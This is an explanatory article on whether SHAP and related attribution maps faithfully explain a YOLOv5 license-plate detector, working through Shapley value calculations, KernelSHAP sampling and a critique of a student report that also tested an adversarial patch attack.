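# Do SHAP and Other Attribution Maps Show How a License-Plate Detector Decides?

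## What would it mean for a map to show how a license-plate detector decides?

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its contribution to one output of a model. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image, and many call it a saliency map. They compute it post hoc, meaning after training, for neural networks that weren't designed to explain their outputs. Most of the methods began with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Work on object detectors, which also locate objects, came later and is growing fast. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, counted 1,070 Google Scholar results for "Explainable AI" together with "Object Detection" from 2022, and 3,680 from 2024.

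A license-plate detector is among the simplest object detectors. It takes a photograph of a street or car park and returns a rectangle around each plate, which another program can then crop and read. SHAP is a well-known method for explaining such detections. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, basing it on a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. Laskowski and Sadkowski applied a version of SHAP to a plate detector in *Interpreting License Plate Detection Model*, a 2024 University of Warsaw course report, and concluded that the model focuses on regions such as the plate.

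A map that highlights the plate is consistent with two explanations. The detector may find plates by their characters and border, or the map may merely mark the spot that any sensible person would point to. We would expect the same highlight equally in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right. To get further, we need to specify what a detector outputs and what exactly a highlighted plate would be evidence for.

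### What the detector outputs

The Warsaw detector is a YOLOv5 model, part of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of networks, which process the whole image in a single pass. *YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, 2022) describes how YOLOv5 divides the image into three grids, with cells 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, using the coarse grid for large objects and the fine one for small objects. The network produces candidates for each cell. Each candidate has four numbers for the position and size of a box, one "objectness" score for whether the box holds any object, and one score per class, which makes six numbers if "license plate" is the only class. On an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the grids have 400, 1,600 and 6,400 cells, so the network produces thousands of candidates even for a photograph of an empty road.

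Software then throws nearly all of them away. Two filters drop the candidates with low objectness or a low class score. A third step, non-maximum suppression, deals with duplicates, since several candidates usually land on the same plate. Terven and Cordova-Esparza (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, set out the procedure: sort the surviving boxes by confidence, keep the top one, delete every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeat with whatever is left. (Some newer detectors manage without this step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, present one, though they note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it.)

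Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose two boxes around the same plate are each 100 pixels wide and 30 high, and the second is 20 pixels to the right of the first. They share 80 × 30 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 3,000 + 3,000 − 2,400 = 3,600, so the IoU is 0.67. If the second box is also 10 pixels lower, the shared area falls to 1,600, the total area rises to 4,400, and the IoU drops to 0.36. Because plates are wide and flat, even a small vertical shift lowers the IoU sharply. With a threshold of 0.5, non-maximum suppression would delete the second box when it is shifted only to the right but keep it when it is also shifted down, and the detector would then report two plates where there is one.

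An attribution method explains a single number, but a detector outputs many boxes. The analyst therefore has to pick one predicted box, the target box, and score how well that detection holds up when parts of the image change. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines such a score for a method called D-RISE. After each change to the image, D-RISE compares every new candidate box with the target box, multiplies their IoU by the similarity of their class probabilities and by the candidate's objectness, and keeps the highest product.

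With only one class, the class term in that product always equals 1, because it is the cosine similarity of two positive single numbers. The score is therefore IoU times objectness. If the best remaining candidate has an IoU of 0.67 with the target and an objectness of 0.9, the score is about 0.6. The shortfall from 1 comes partly from lower confidence and partly from a box that moved sideways, and the finished map does not separate the two.

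### The main families of attribution map

Gradient maps show how much the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. The software calculates this by working backward through the network. Grad-CAM and its relatives produce coarser maps because they stop at an intermediate layer, usually a late one. They use the gradients to weight that layer's activation maps, which are grids showing where the network responded to patterns it has learned.

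Random masking needs no access to the network's internals. The analyst hides random parts of the image many times, reruns the detector each time, and adds up the masks, giving more weight to those that preserved the detection. Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000 masks per image, which took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 on a data-center graphics card.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, also come from hiding and showing regions, but each region's value is its average contribution across different combinations of the others. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with local gradients and with covering one region at a time, because Shapley values explicitly allow a region's effect to depend on which others are present. For example, the characters on a plate might add a lot to the score when the bumper is hidden and very little when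 it is visible.

These families measure different things, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions. For Shapley methods, the most important assumption is often what counts as an "absent" feature.

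### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing models, argued for keeping apart two terms that were already in use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Some later work defines faithfulness slightly less strictly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's *behavior* for a particular input, and they argue that even this definition leaves enough open for tests of faithfulness to disagree. The difference between the two definitions matters because a map can describe a model's behavior correctly without describing its reasoning process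 at all.

Faithfulness and plausibility can each occur without the other. Suppose that nearly every training photograph shows the plate on a bumper between two lights, and the detector has come to depend on that arrangement. This would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. An accurate map would highlight the bumper and the lights. It would be faithful but implausible, and an engineer might well mistake it for a bug in the mapping software.

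A program could ignore the network's workings and paint the inside of the predicted box red. On every correct detection, the red would land on the plate. People would find this map convincing, but it would contain no information beyond the box they already had. They are more likely to make this mistake with detectors than with classifiers because a detector's output already includes a location.

The red-box program would also do well on a common test of maps. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes plausibility scores, which count how many important pixels fall inside a region that a person drew around the object. The paper warns that the more reasonable-looking map may misrepresent the features the model uses. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to such tests, because a map can match the hand-drawn box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

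Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgment of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of its faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. In a footnote, they list the original SHAP paper among those that conflate faithfulness and plausibility. The charge has some basis, since Lundberg and Lee's abstract presents "better consistency with human intuition" as a merit of their new methods, alongside computational performance. Laskowski and Sadkowski also comment on plausibility when they describe their SHAP results as "coherent with intuition".

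Still, plausibility has some value as a clue, and there is some evidence of how much it has for detectors. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two detectors, one of them a small YOLOv5, on 69,400 driving images. They then tracked the eyes of 49 people as they searched 160 street scenes for vehicles, and of 27 people as they searched another 160. They turned the gaze data into heatmaps and scored these as if they were explanations of the networks, by deleting or inserting the highlighted areas and recording the change in the detector's confidence. In most comparisons the gaze maps scored as more faithful than the gradient-based maps, although the viewers knew nothing about how the networks worked. With image classifiers the result was the opposite.

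Liu and colleagues infer that detectors and people may use similar parts of a street scene. They may be right, but the same result is a reason not to treat a highlight in the right place as proof of how a detector decides, because a map made without access to the network scored as a better explanation than maps computed from it. Across images, the YOLO maps' similarity to human gaze was also only weakly correlated with their insertion score (0.18, or about 3% of the variation) and had no detectable correlation with their deletion score.

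### Four claims that a glowing plate might support

Most people who ask whether a detector "really uses" the plate are asking about causal use. A model uses a feature causally if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions this way, because most methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. Masking is closer to a causal test than most methods, because it changes the pixels and reruns the detector. But it is unclear which feature the change removed. A gray patch over a plate removes the characters, the border and the plate's contrast with the bumper at once, and the patch is itself a new feature in the image.

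So "the map shows that the detector uses the plate" could mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Covering the plate lowers the detection score.
2. The plate matters more than the context, meaning everything in the image outside it, such as the bumper, the rest of the car and the road.
3. The detector uses the properties that make the thing a plate, such as its characters and border.
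4. The map describes the internal computation that turns the image into a detection.

One of these claims can hold while another fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the detector gives the intact photograph a score of 0.9. If covering the plate lowers the score to 0.5, claim 1 holds. If covering everything except the plate lowers it to 0.2, claim 2 fails, at least by this measure. Now suppose instead that hiding the context barely lowers the score, but that replacing the plate with a blank white rectangle also gives 0.9. Claim 2 then seems to hold, but claim 3 is doubtful because the detector responds to any bright rectangle of roughly the right shape.

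A map that colors whole regions could look the same whether the characters mattered or only the bright rectangle did. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, make the general point that pixels, patches and similar units can locate important regions but reveal little about their structure. They instead assign Shapley values to shapes, each with a scale and a geometry. On a plate, this could in principle separate the characters' strokes from the rectangle around them.

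Claim 4 is a different sort of claim. Two networks could give identical scores on every masked version of a photograph but reach those scores by different internal steps. A masking method uses only the scores, so it would produce the same map for both. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They make that assumption explicit but don't argue that it is true.

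### The two readings

People who defend attribution maps start from the fact that the numbers come from the model. Petsiuk and colleagues say masking methods are arguably more intuitive because they directly measure how the output changes when part of the input is removed, without rules of thumb about how importance flows back through the layers. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes the wider philosophical case that science routinely relies on simplifications, and that an approximate explanation can give justified understanding if its users admit it is approximate and test it against evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg, though strict about human judgment, partly agree. They think perfect faithfulness will probably never be found, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful *enough* for a given model, task or kind of input.

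Critics question why people believe the maps. Oh's summary of the opposing view includes Cynthia Rudin's objection that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's behavior and give no access to its mechanism, and a warning from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues that such methods create "false hope" in critical applications. Petsiuk and colleagues concede that confirmation bias can mislead anyone who assesses maps by eye alone. Expertise does not seem to protect against this, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

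How much of this applies to the plate depends on the claim. The defenders have the stronger case on claim 1, because a masking-based map is little more than a summary of how the score changed when pixels were hidden. The critics' worry begins when a viewer goes on to accept claim 3 or 4 because the map looks right. It is weaker when the map looks wrong. Some of the D-RISE maps highlighted the ski poles when the detector had found skis, and a tap outside the box when it had found a sink. Hardly anyone asked to mark the skis would have marked the poles, so a tendency to highlight sensible-looking places is a poor explanation for those maps, though it is a good explanation for a highlighted license plate.

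## How does SHAP divide a detection score among image regions?

SHAP, like D-RISE, hides parts of an image and reruns the detector, but it turns the resulting scores into a map differently. It uses a rule from Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953, online edition 2009) for calculating what each player in a cooperative game can expect to gain.

In a later paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley illustrated the rule with a market in gloves. Each person owns one glove, either left or right. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. Each owner's share is the money their arrival adds, averaged over all the orders in which the owners could arrive. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. SHAP applies the same rule with image regions in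 place of the owners and the detection score in place of the money.

### From a photograph to a set of scores

A 640-by-640 image has 409,600 pixels, and hiding any one of them would hardly affect a detector. The analyst therefore groups neighboring pixels into segments and hides or shows each segment as a whole. Segments may be squares in a grid or irregular patches of similar color, called "superpixels". *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023), a method for computing Shapley values for object detectors, uses square patches and spreads each patch's contribution evenly over its pixels.

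The way the image is divided into segments limits what the map can show. If one segment contains half the plate and part of the bumper, no later step can separate their contributions to the score.

The next choice is the baseline, which replaces each hidden segment. A segment can't simply be removed, because every pixel the detector receives must have some color. Kuroki and Yamasaki paint hidden patches black. Other options include the image's mean color, a blur or a realistic fill.

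Lundberg and Lee's own definition is more demanding. It averages the model's output over all the inputs that match the visible part, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can list every such photograph, so they assume first that the features are independent of each other and then that the model is linear, which lets them replace each missing feature with its average value. Neither assumption is believable for a street scene and a deep network, so it seems better to treat a flat color as a separate choice than as an approximation to the definition. Filling regions with a flat color also produces images unlike those the detector saw in training.

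The analyst also needs a value function, v(S), that turns each masked image into one number. It is the detector's score when only the segments in the set S are visible and the baseline covers the rest. For v(S), Kuroki and Yamasaki use the D-RISE score without its separate objectness term.

The choice of v can greatly change the map. Suppose v were the highest confidence of any box in the photograph. If there were two cars, v would stay high after the target plate was hidden, because the detector would still find the other plate, so the target plate would get little credit for its own detection.

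### Averaging over every order

Detector A, an invented example, scores a photograph cut into three segments: the plate, the rest of the car, and the background. The score is 0 when nothing is visible. The plate alone scores 0.5, the rest of the car alone scores 0, and the two together score 0.9. The background never changes the score.

Now start from the fully covered image and uncover the segments one at a time. There are six possible orders:

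| Order of appearance | Plate adds | Car adds | Background adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, car, background | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plate, background, car | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Background, plate, car | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Car, plate, background | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, background, plate | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, car, plate | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and the map colors each segment accordingly. The general formula does the same calculation without listing the orders:

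$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of segment i, and N is the set of all n segments. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out segment i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The bracket is the amount segment i adds to the score when only the segments in S are already visible. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), so n! is the number of possible orders of the segments. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the segments in S all come before i and the others all come after it.

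For the plate, S can be empty or contain the car, the background, or both. The fractions for these four sets are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding the plate raises the score by 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.7, as in the table.

### Why this rule and not another

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that has four particular properties. One is that the contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the intact image minus the score of the fully covered one. For detector A, they add up to 0.9. A region colored as 0.2 on the map therefore contributes 0.2 to the detection score, whereas Kuroki and Yamasaki object that earlier maps for detectors showed only relative importance. Contributions can also be negative, for example if a glare spot lowers the score.

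Symmetry means that two segments get the same value if they add the same amount to every group of other segments. Two fog lights that always changed the detection score by the same amount would get equal credit, wherever they were in the photograph.

SHAP assigns zero to any segment that never changes the score, such as the background here. The program that paints every predicted box red would break this rule whenever a box contained such a segment.

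The last property, additivity, means that the map for the sum of two scores is the sum of their two maps. An analyst who can't decide between a black and a gray baseline can therefore average the two scores for each mask to get the average of the two maps. Additivity doesn't help separate box position from confidence in a D-RISE-style score, because that score multiplies them.

Shapley's original list had only three axioms. Narahari's lecture notes *The Shapley Value* (2012) show how one of them covers both the requirement that the shares add up to the total and the requirement that a player with no effect gets zero. It defines a "carrier" as a group that includes every player who can affect the result, and requires the shares of any carrier's members to add up to the whole total. The plate and the car are a carrier for detector A, so their shares must add up to 0.9, which leaves nothing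 for the background.

The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms also gives a second way to calculate detector A's numbers. Its main step is to write v as a weighted sum of simple games, each of which scores 1 if every member of a particular group is visible and 0 otherwise. Detector A's v is 0.5 times the game for the plate plus 0.4 times the game for the plate and car together. The plate must get all of the 0.5. The symmetry axiom requires the 0.4 to be split equally, so the plate gets 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the car gets 0.2. The equal split comes from that axiom, not from a measurement on any masked image.

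Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different set of requirements. They treat an explanation as a small model that starts from a base score and adds φᵢ for every visible segment. This model must match the detector's score exactly on the intact image ("local accuracy"), and features missing from the original input must have a value of zero ("missingness"). The third requirement, "consistency", compares two detectors. If a segment adds at least as much to the score in the new detector as in the old one, whichever other segments are visible, its value must not fall. Suppose that retraining raises detector A's score for the plate without the car from 0.5 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The plate's value then rises to 0.75, and the car's falls to 0.15. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

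They also compared the rule with people's judgment. In one test, 52 people divided $5 of winnings among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The group's winnings in dollars equaled the highest individual score. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. Over this test and a similar one about symptoms of illness, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with two rival methods. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgment is weaker here than for heatmaps, because the participants knew exactly what determined the winnings. But the result supports Shapley's rule only as a way to share credit and is not evidence about maps of neural networks.

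The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide a given v, but as Sarpong and Commey point out, it leaves the choice of v open. Two analysts who use different baselines can get different maps, each exactly correct for its own v. Analysts also don't have to accept the axioms. Sarpong and Commey mention an alternative from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every group S instead of to every order.

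### Estimating the values from a sample

The exact calculation for Detector A needs only eight versions of the image, including the intact and fully covered ones. Each extra segment doubles the number, so n segments need 2ⁿ images. Ten segments need 1,024, twenty need about a million, and fifty need about 10¹⁵. At the speed Petsiuk and colleagues reported for D-RISE, a single photograph would take about four hours with twenty segments and some 500,000 years with fifty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above twenty features.

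Lundberg and Lee's solution, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression. Each masked image becomes a row of data, with a 1 for each visible segment, a 0 for each hidden one, and the detector's score alongside. The software then looks for the contributions that best predict the scores, by minimizing the weighted sum of squared errors. A mask that leaves |S| of the n segments visible gets the weight

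$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where the term in tall parentheses is the number of different sets of that size. For the intact image and the fully covered one, the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match both exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all 2ⁿ masks and these weights, the regression returns the exact Shapley values.

KernelSHAP reduces the number of model runs by using only a random sample of masks. The software draws masks with higher weights more often, and these are the masks that show or hide very few segments. With ten segments, about 39% of the draws show exactly one segment or hide exactly one. Each masked image also helps estimate the contributions of all segments at once. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than an earlier method that sampled separately for each feature.

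A very small sample can produce badly wrong contributions. With three segments, the six partly masked images all have equal weight. Suppose the software draws only three of them for detector A: the plate alone, the car alone, and the plate with the background. The best fit is 0.5 for the plate, 0.2 for the car and 0.2 for the background. The background looks as important as the car, although it never changes the score. The contributions still add up to 0.9 because the regression constrains their sum, so a correct total doesn't show that the sample was large enough. Adding the image in which only the plate is hidden restores the contributions to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.

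That fourth image is the complement of the first, showing exactly what the first hides. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed always drawing masks in such pairs and found that the estimates converged faster. *shapr* (2025), which describes an R and Python package for Shapley values, presents pairing as a simple way to reduce the noise.

Covert and Lee also measured the error by estimating SHAP values 250 times for one prediction about a person's income. Nearly all the error was random variation between runs, with almost no bias. They conjectured that the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, and *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed this mathematically. Halving the noise in a map therefore takes about four times as many masks.

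On a finished map, sampling noise appears as faint positive and negative speckle over segments that don't matter, and it can swap the order of segments with similar values. An analyst can expose the noise by repeating the calculation with new random masks and seeing which colors change. The original KernelSHAP gives no margin of error, but Covert and Lee show how to estimate one and use it to decide when to stop sampling.

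Dividing a photograph into more segments requires more masks, but far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible for n segments. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives a bound for scores that stay within fixed limits, as detection scores do. If the main sampling error grows no faster than the number of segments, on the order of n(log n)⁴ masks is enough to keep KernelSHAP's remaining error from dominating. The bound leaves out the constant, so it doesn't give the number of masks a particular photograph needs.

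Kuroki and Yamasaki avoid the regression by sampling masks at several evenly spaced levels of visibility and, at each level, comparing the average score when a patch is visible with the average when it is hidden. D-RISE samples at a single level, and they show that D-RISE's map of the same detection can change a great deal with that level. Averaging over several levels makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice. They acknowledge that approximations like theirs may not satisfy the Shapley properties exactly.

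### An average of interventions

The best reason to call SHAP causal is that each v(S) comes from an actual intervention on the image. If two masked images differ only in whether the plate is visible, changing those pixels caused the difference in score. Sarpong and Commey, who warn against causal readings of most attributions, call this kind of replacement a "hard intervention". But it only changes the photograph, and graying out the plate's pixels is different from photographing the same car without a plate.

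The causal argument works better when hidden regions are filled with gray than under Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which averages the score over photographs that match the visible regions. The original definition would give the car some credit even if the detector ignored it completely, because many photographs that match a visible car also have a plate in the usual place, so their average score is higher than the average for photographs in general. With a gray baseline, uncovering the car would never change that detector's score, so the car's value would be zero.

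Even with a fixed baseline, the map shows only the average effect of the interventions, reducing Detector A's eight scores to three numbers. Uncovering the plate adds 0.5 to the score when the car is hidden and 0.9 when the car is visible, but the map gives only the average, 0.7. Using the map to predict the score for one region alone would give 0.7 for the plate and 0.2 for the car, but the detector's actual scores are 0.5 and 0.

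## What does the license-plate study show?

For their course report, Laskowski and Sadkowski attacked a published plate detector with a pattern designed to make it fail. They also mapped its detections with SHAP and compared the maps with and without the attack. They based their conclusion about the detector's focus on the maps, but the attack is better evidence about cause and effect.

### The detector and its accuracy

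The students didn't train the detector themselves. They used *yolov5m-license-plate*, by the Hugging Face user keremberke, a medium-sized YOLOv5 network. Its author had fine-tuned it for plates, which means continuing the training of an existing network on new photographs. Laskowski and Sadkowski put the dataset at 8,832 images. (The dataset's card, Augmented Startups' *Vehicle Registration Plates Dataset* (2022), lists 8,823, so two digits have probably changed places.)

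The detector's mean average precision, or mAP@0.5, is 0.988 on the validation set, out of a maximum of 1. To calculate mAP@0.5, an evaluator sorts all the predicted boxes by confidence and counts a box as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn plate box is at least 0.5. Going down the list, the evaluator tracks precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all real plates found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall. mAP is the mean of the average precision for each class, so with only one class here, the two are equal.

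The detector finds nearly every plate in the validation photographs, with few false alarms. But if those photographs also show plates on bumpers, a detector that relied on bumpers could score just as well. The measure also allows some error in position, so a box 20 pixels too far to the right can still count as fully correct.

### How the students made their maps

They explained one detection per photograph. An algorithm called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) divided the photograph into superpixels, and the baseline was the mean color of the image. The value function was

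$$v(S) = p_S \times \mathrm{IoU}(B, B_S)$$

where B is the target box, B_S is the box that the detector predicts when only the segments in S are visible, and p_S is the class probability of that box.

The students do not report how many segments, masked images or photographs they used for their maps, so a reader can't judge how much of the result is sampling noise. Their choice of fill may also raise the plate's attribution. In a mostly gray photograph, covering a white plate and its black characters with the mean color changes the image much more than covering a gray bumper does.

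The students saw in the maps that the segment containing the plate made a positive contribution with or without the attack, while the segment containing the attacking pattern made a negative one.

### The patch attack

The attack is Lee and Kolter's version of an earlier method called DPatch. It places a square patch on the photograph, here 250 by 250 pixels in a 640 by 640 image, or about 15% of the area. Smaller patches did not work. Software trains the patch by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to increase the detector's errors. The students trained theirs on 100 random photographs for 50,000 rounds, which took 12 hours, and saw no significant improvement after about 30,000.

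The trained patch removed 33% of the original detections. A random patch of the same size in the same place, used as a control, removed only 2%. The extra 31 percentage points therefore came from the trained pattern, not from what the patch covered.

The 33% may overstate how well the attack works, though. A graph in the appendix shows that the number of images in which the detector still found anything leveled off at about 67 during training. There were 100 training images, so this closely matches a 33% loss, and the students may have measured that loss on the same photographs they used to train the patch. The patch would probably do worse on new ones. Even 33% was less than the students expected from the original DPatch paper. They suggest several reasons, including that the version of YOLO was newer, that plates are easy to find, and that there is only one class, so the attack can't make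 the detector confuse one class with another.

Most of the successes came when the patch was close to the plate or overlapped it, and the students conclude that its effects are mainly local. But the patch always had the same position, so they were comparing photographs in which the plate was near that spot with photographs in which it wasn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the plate. Moving the patch within one photograph would be a better test.

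Even if the effect is local, it isn't evidence for the plate over the bumper, because the bumper is right next to the plate. A trained pattern also doesn't have to resemble anything on a real car. The attack is good causal evidence that pixels near a plate can make the detector miss it, but it doesn't show whether the detector normally relies on what is in that area.

The random patches provide a second piece of causal evidence. The students note that the detector still found the plate when a random patch overlapped it, so an intact plate is not necessary for detection. Perhaps the visible part of the plate was enough, or perhaps the rest of the car was. The students don't report how much of each plate the patch covered, so we can't tell which.

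### Comparing the maps

The students made SHAP maps for three versions of each photograph: the original, one with the trained patch, and one with the random patch. They then compared the maps in pairs.

| Maps compared | Same most positive segment | Same most negative segment | Mean absolute difference per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and trained patch | 84% | 29% | 0.0249 |
| Original and random patch | 92% | 38% | 0.0143 |
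| Trained and random patch | 86% | 32% | 0.0198 |

By all three measures, the trained patch changed the original map more than the random patch did. Laskowski and Sadkowski present this result as a list of inequalities, one of which contains a slip. It compares the most *positive* segment under the trained patch with the most *negative* segment under the random patch, which gives the false inequality 0.84 < 0.38. They presumably meant to compare the most positive segment under each patch, which gives the true inequality 0.84 < 0.92.

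They also argue that the original and random-patch maps must be similar because both differ from the trained-patch maps by about the same amount, but this doesn't follow. Two towns can each be 100 kilometers from Warsaw and 200 kilometers from each other. Comparing the original and random-patch maps directly gives better evidence, but the results are mixed. The most positive segment usually stayed the same, while the most negative one changed in 62% of photographs.

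That 62% is surprisingly high for a random patch that left 98% of detections in place. The patch may often have become the most negative segment. Some of the change may also be sampling noise, which the students could have measured by mapping the same untouched photograph twice, but they report no such comparison.

Whether these gaps are statistically significant also depends on the number of photographs. If there were 100, as in the patch's training set, and we treat the comparisons as independent, the gap between 84% and 92% would be about 1.8 standard errors, and the gap between 29% and 38% about 1.4. Neither would reach the usual significance threshold of about two.

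It is also unclear which photographs the table covers. In an appendix, the students write that all their SHAP values are zero when the detector finds nothing, so those maps have no most positive segment. If the trained patch had prevented detection in a third of the mapped photographs, and these had counted as changes, the most positive segment could have stayed the same in at most about 67% of them. The figure in the table is 84%. The students may have mapped a different set of photographs, or they may have left out most of those with no detection, in which case the comparison mainly covers photographs on which the attack failed. To avoid the zeros, they suggest turning off non-maximum suppression and scoring the candidate box closest to the target.

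### Was the top segment the plate?

All the figures in the table compare one map with another, and none shows where the most positive segment was. The table would contain the same 84% if the bumper had been the most positive segment in every original photograph and had stayed so under the trained patch in 84% of them.

The students were aware of this gap. In their appendix, they propose a measure that equals 1 if the most positive segment overlaps the target box and 0 if it doesn't, but they did not calculate it. Their statement that the model focuses on regions such as the plate is therefore based on looking at maps, three of which they print. The measure would also be lenient because any overlap counts, so a large bumper segment would score 1 if it touched the edge of the box.

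### How the score favors the plate

Multiplying by IoU gives a masked photograph a high score only if the detector still draws a box in the right place, so a second car's plate can't keep the score high when the target plate is hidden.

But deciding whether a plate is present and drawing a precise box around it are different tasks, and the plate's edges are the best evidence for where the box should go. The plate can therefore receive attribution for the box's position even if the detector's confidence comes mostly from the car.

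Detector B, another invented example, has high confidence whenever the car is visible but places the box badly when the plate is covered. Its IoU is then 0.3, which for a plate of 100 by 30 pixels corresponds to a box about 20 pixels too far sideways and 13 pixels too low.

| Visible segments | Confidence | IoU with target box | Confidence × IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 |
| Plate only | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
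| Car only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Plate and car | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

With confidence alone, the Shapley values are 0.15 for the plate and 0.75 for the car. With the IoU factor, they are 0.465 for the plate and 0.435 for the car. The detector is the same, but the plate's value is now slightly higher than the car's, and the plate would be the most positive segment on the map.

The IoU factor doesn't guarantee this result. If the detector could locate the plate more accurately from the bumper, so that its box had an IoU of 0.8 even with the plate covered, the car would get 0.66 and the plate 0.24. A map that ranks the plate highest is therefore some evidence that the detector doesn't work purely from bumpers, though weaker evidence than it would be without the IoU factor.

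In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) show a similar shift in real detections. Their method, VX-CODE, can start from a blank image and add, at each step, whichever patches of the photograph raise the detection score most. The score multiplies IoU by class similarity, and they varied the weight of each. The patches for a surfboard came from near its front and rear when nearly all the weight was on IoU, but from its rear and the sea outside the box when nearly all the weight was on class similarity. For an apple, the same change moved the highlight from around the outline of its box to the apple itself and other apples in the photograph.

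### Which claims the study supports

The Warsaw maps reasonably support only the weakest of the four claims that a highlighted plate might be evidence for, namely that covering the plate lowers the detection score. In the maps the students inspected, the plate's segment had a positive value, which means that uncovering it raised the score on average.

Showing that the plate matters more than the context would require adding up the values of all the context segments. In a photograph with twelve context segments that each have a value of 0.05, a plate with a value of 0.3 would be the most positive segment, even though the context segments total 0.6. The maps also don't separate the characters and border from the rest of the plate, and neither the maps nor the attack involved looking at the computation inside the network.

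### What other methods find

A map can highlight areas outside the box even with the IoU factor. Some D-RISE maps, such as those for skis and sinks, did so although D-RISE has the same factor. Petsiuk and colleagues usually make each mask from a 16-by-16 grid, keeping each cell visible with a probability of one half. They then enlarge the grid, which softens its edges, and shift it by a random amount so that the cells' positions vary.

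They also averaged the maps of every detection in a category. The average map for sinks had high values above the box, which led them to discover that the labels did not count the tap as part of the sink. In another experiment, they trained a detector on photographs with a blue dot at the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. Afterward, a dot away from any hydrant could produce a false detection, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. So such a map can expose a shortcut outside the object, at least when the shortcut is small and distinct.

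BSED, the Shapley method by Kuroki and Yamasaki, also gives negative contributions, which mark pixels that lower a score. When a small YOLOv5 labeled a dog as a horse, Kuroki and Yamasaki used BSED to map the score for "dog". They masked a few of the pixels with negative values, and the model then gave the correct label.

But the BSED values are approximate, so they don't add up exactly to the intact image's score, as true Shapley values would. With 6,000 masks per image, the total was off by 0.18 on average on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. That is a large error for a score between 0 and 1, although sampling at only one level of visibility gave an error of 0.51. Sampling at several levels took 174 seconds per map, compared with 47 for D-RISE.

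Yamauchi and colleagues object that maps like these treat each region separately, although a detector may need several regions together. They measure the interaction between two patches, which is the Shapley value of the pair, treated as a single patch, minus the value of each patch when the other is absent. For Detector A, the interaction between the plate and the car is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4. This is the part of the score that depends on having both.

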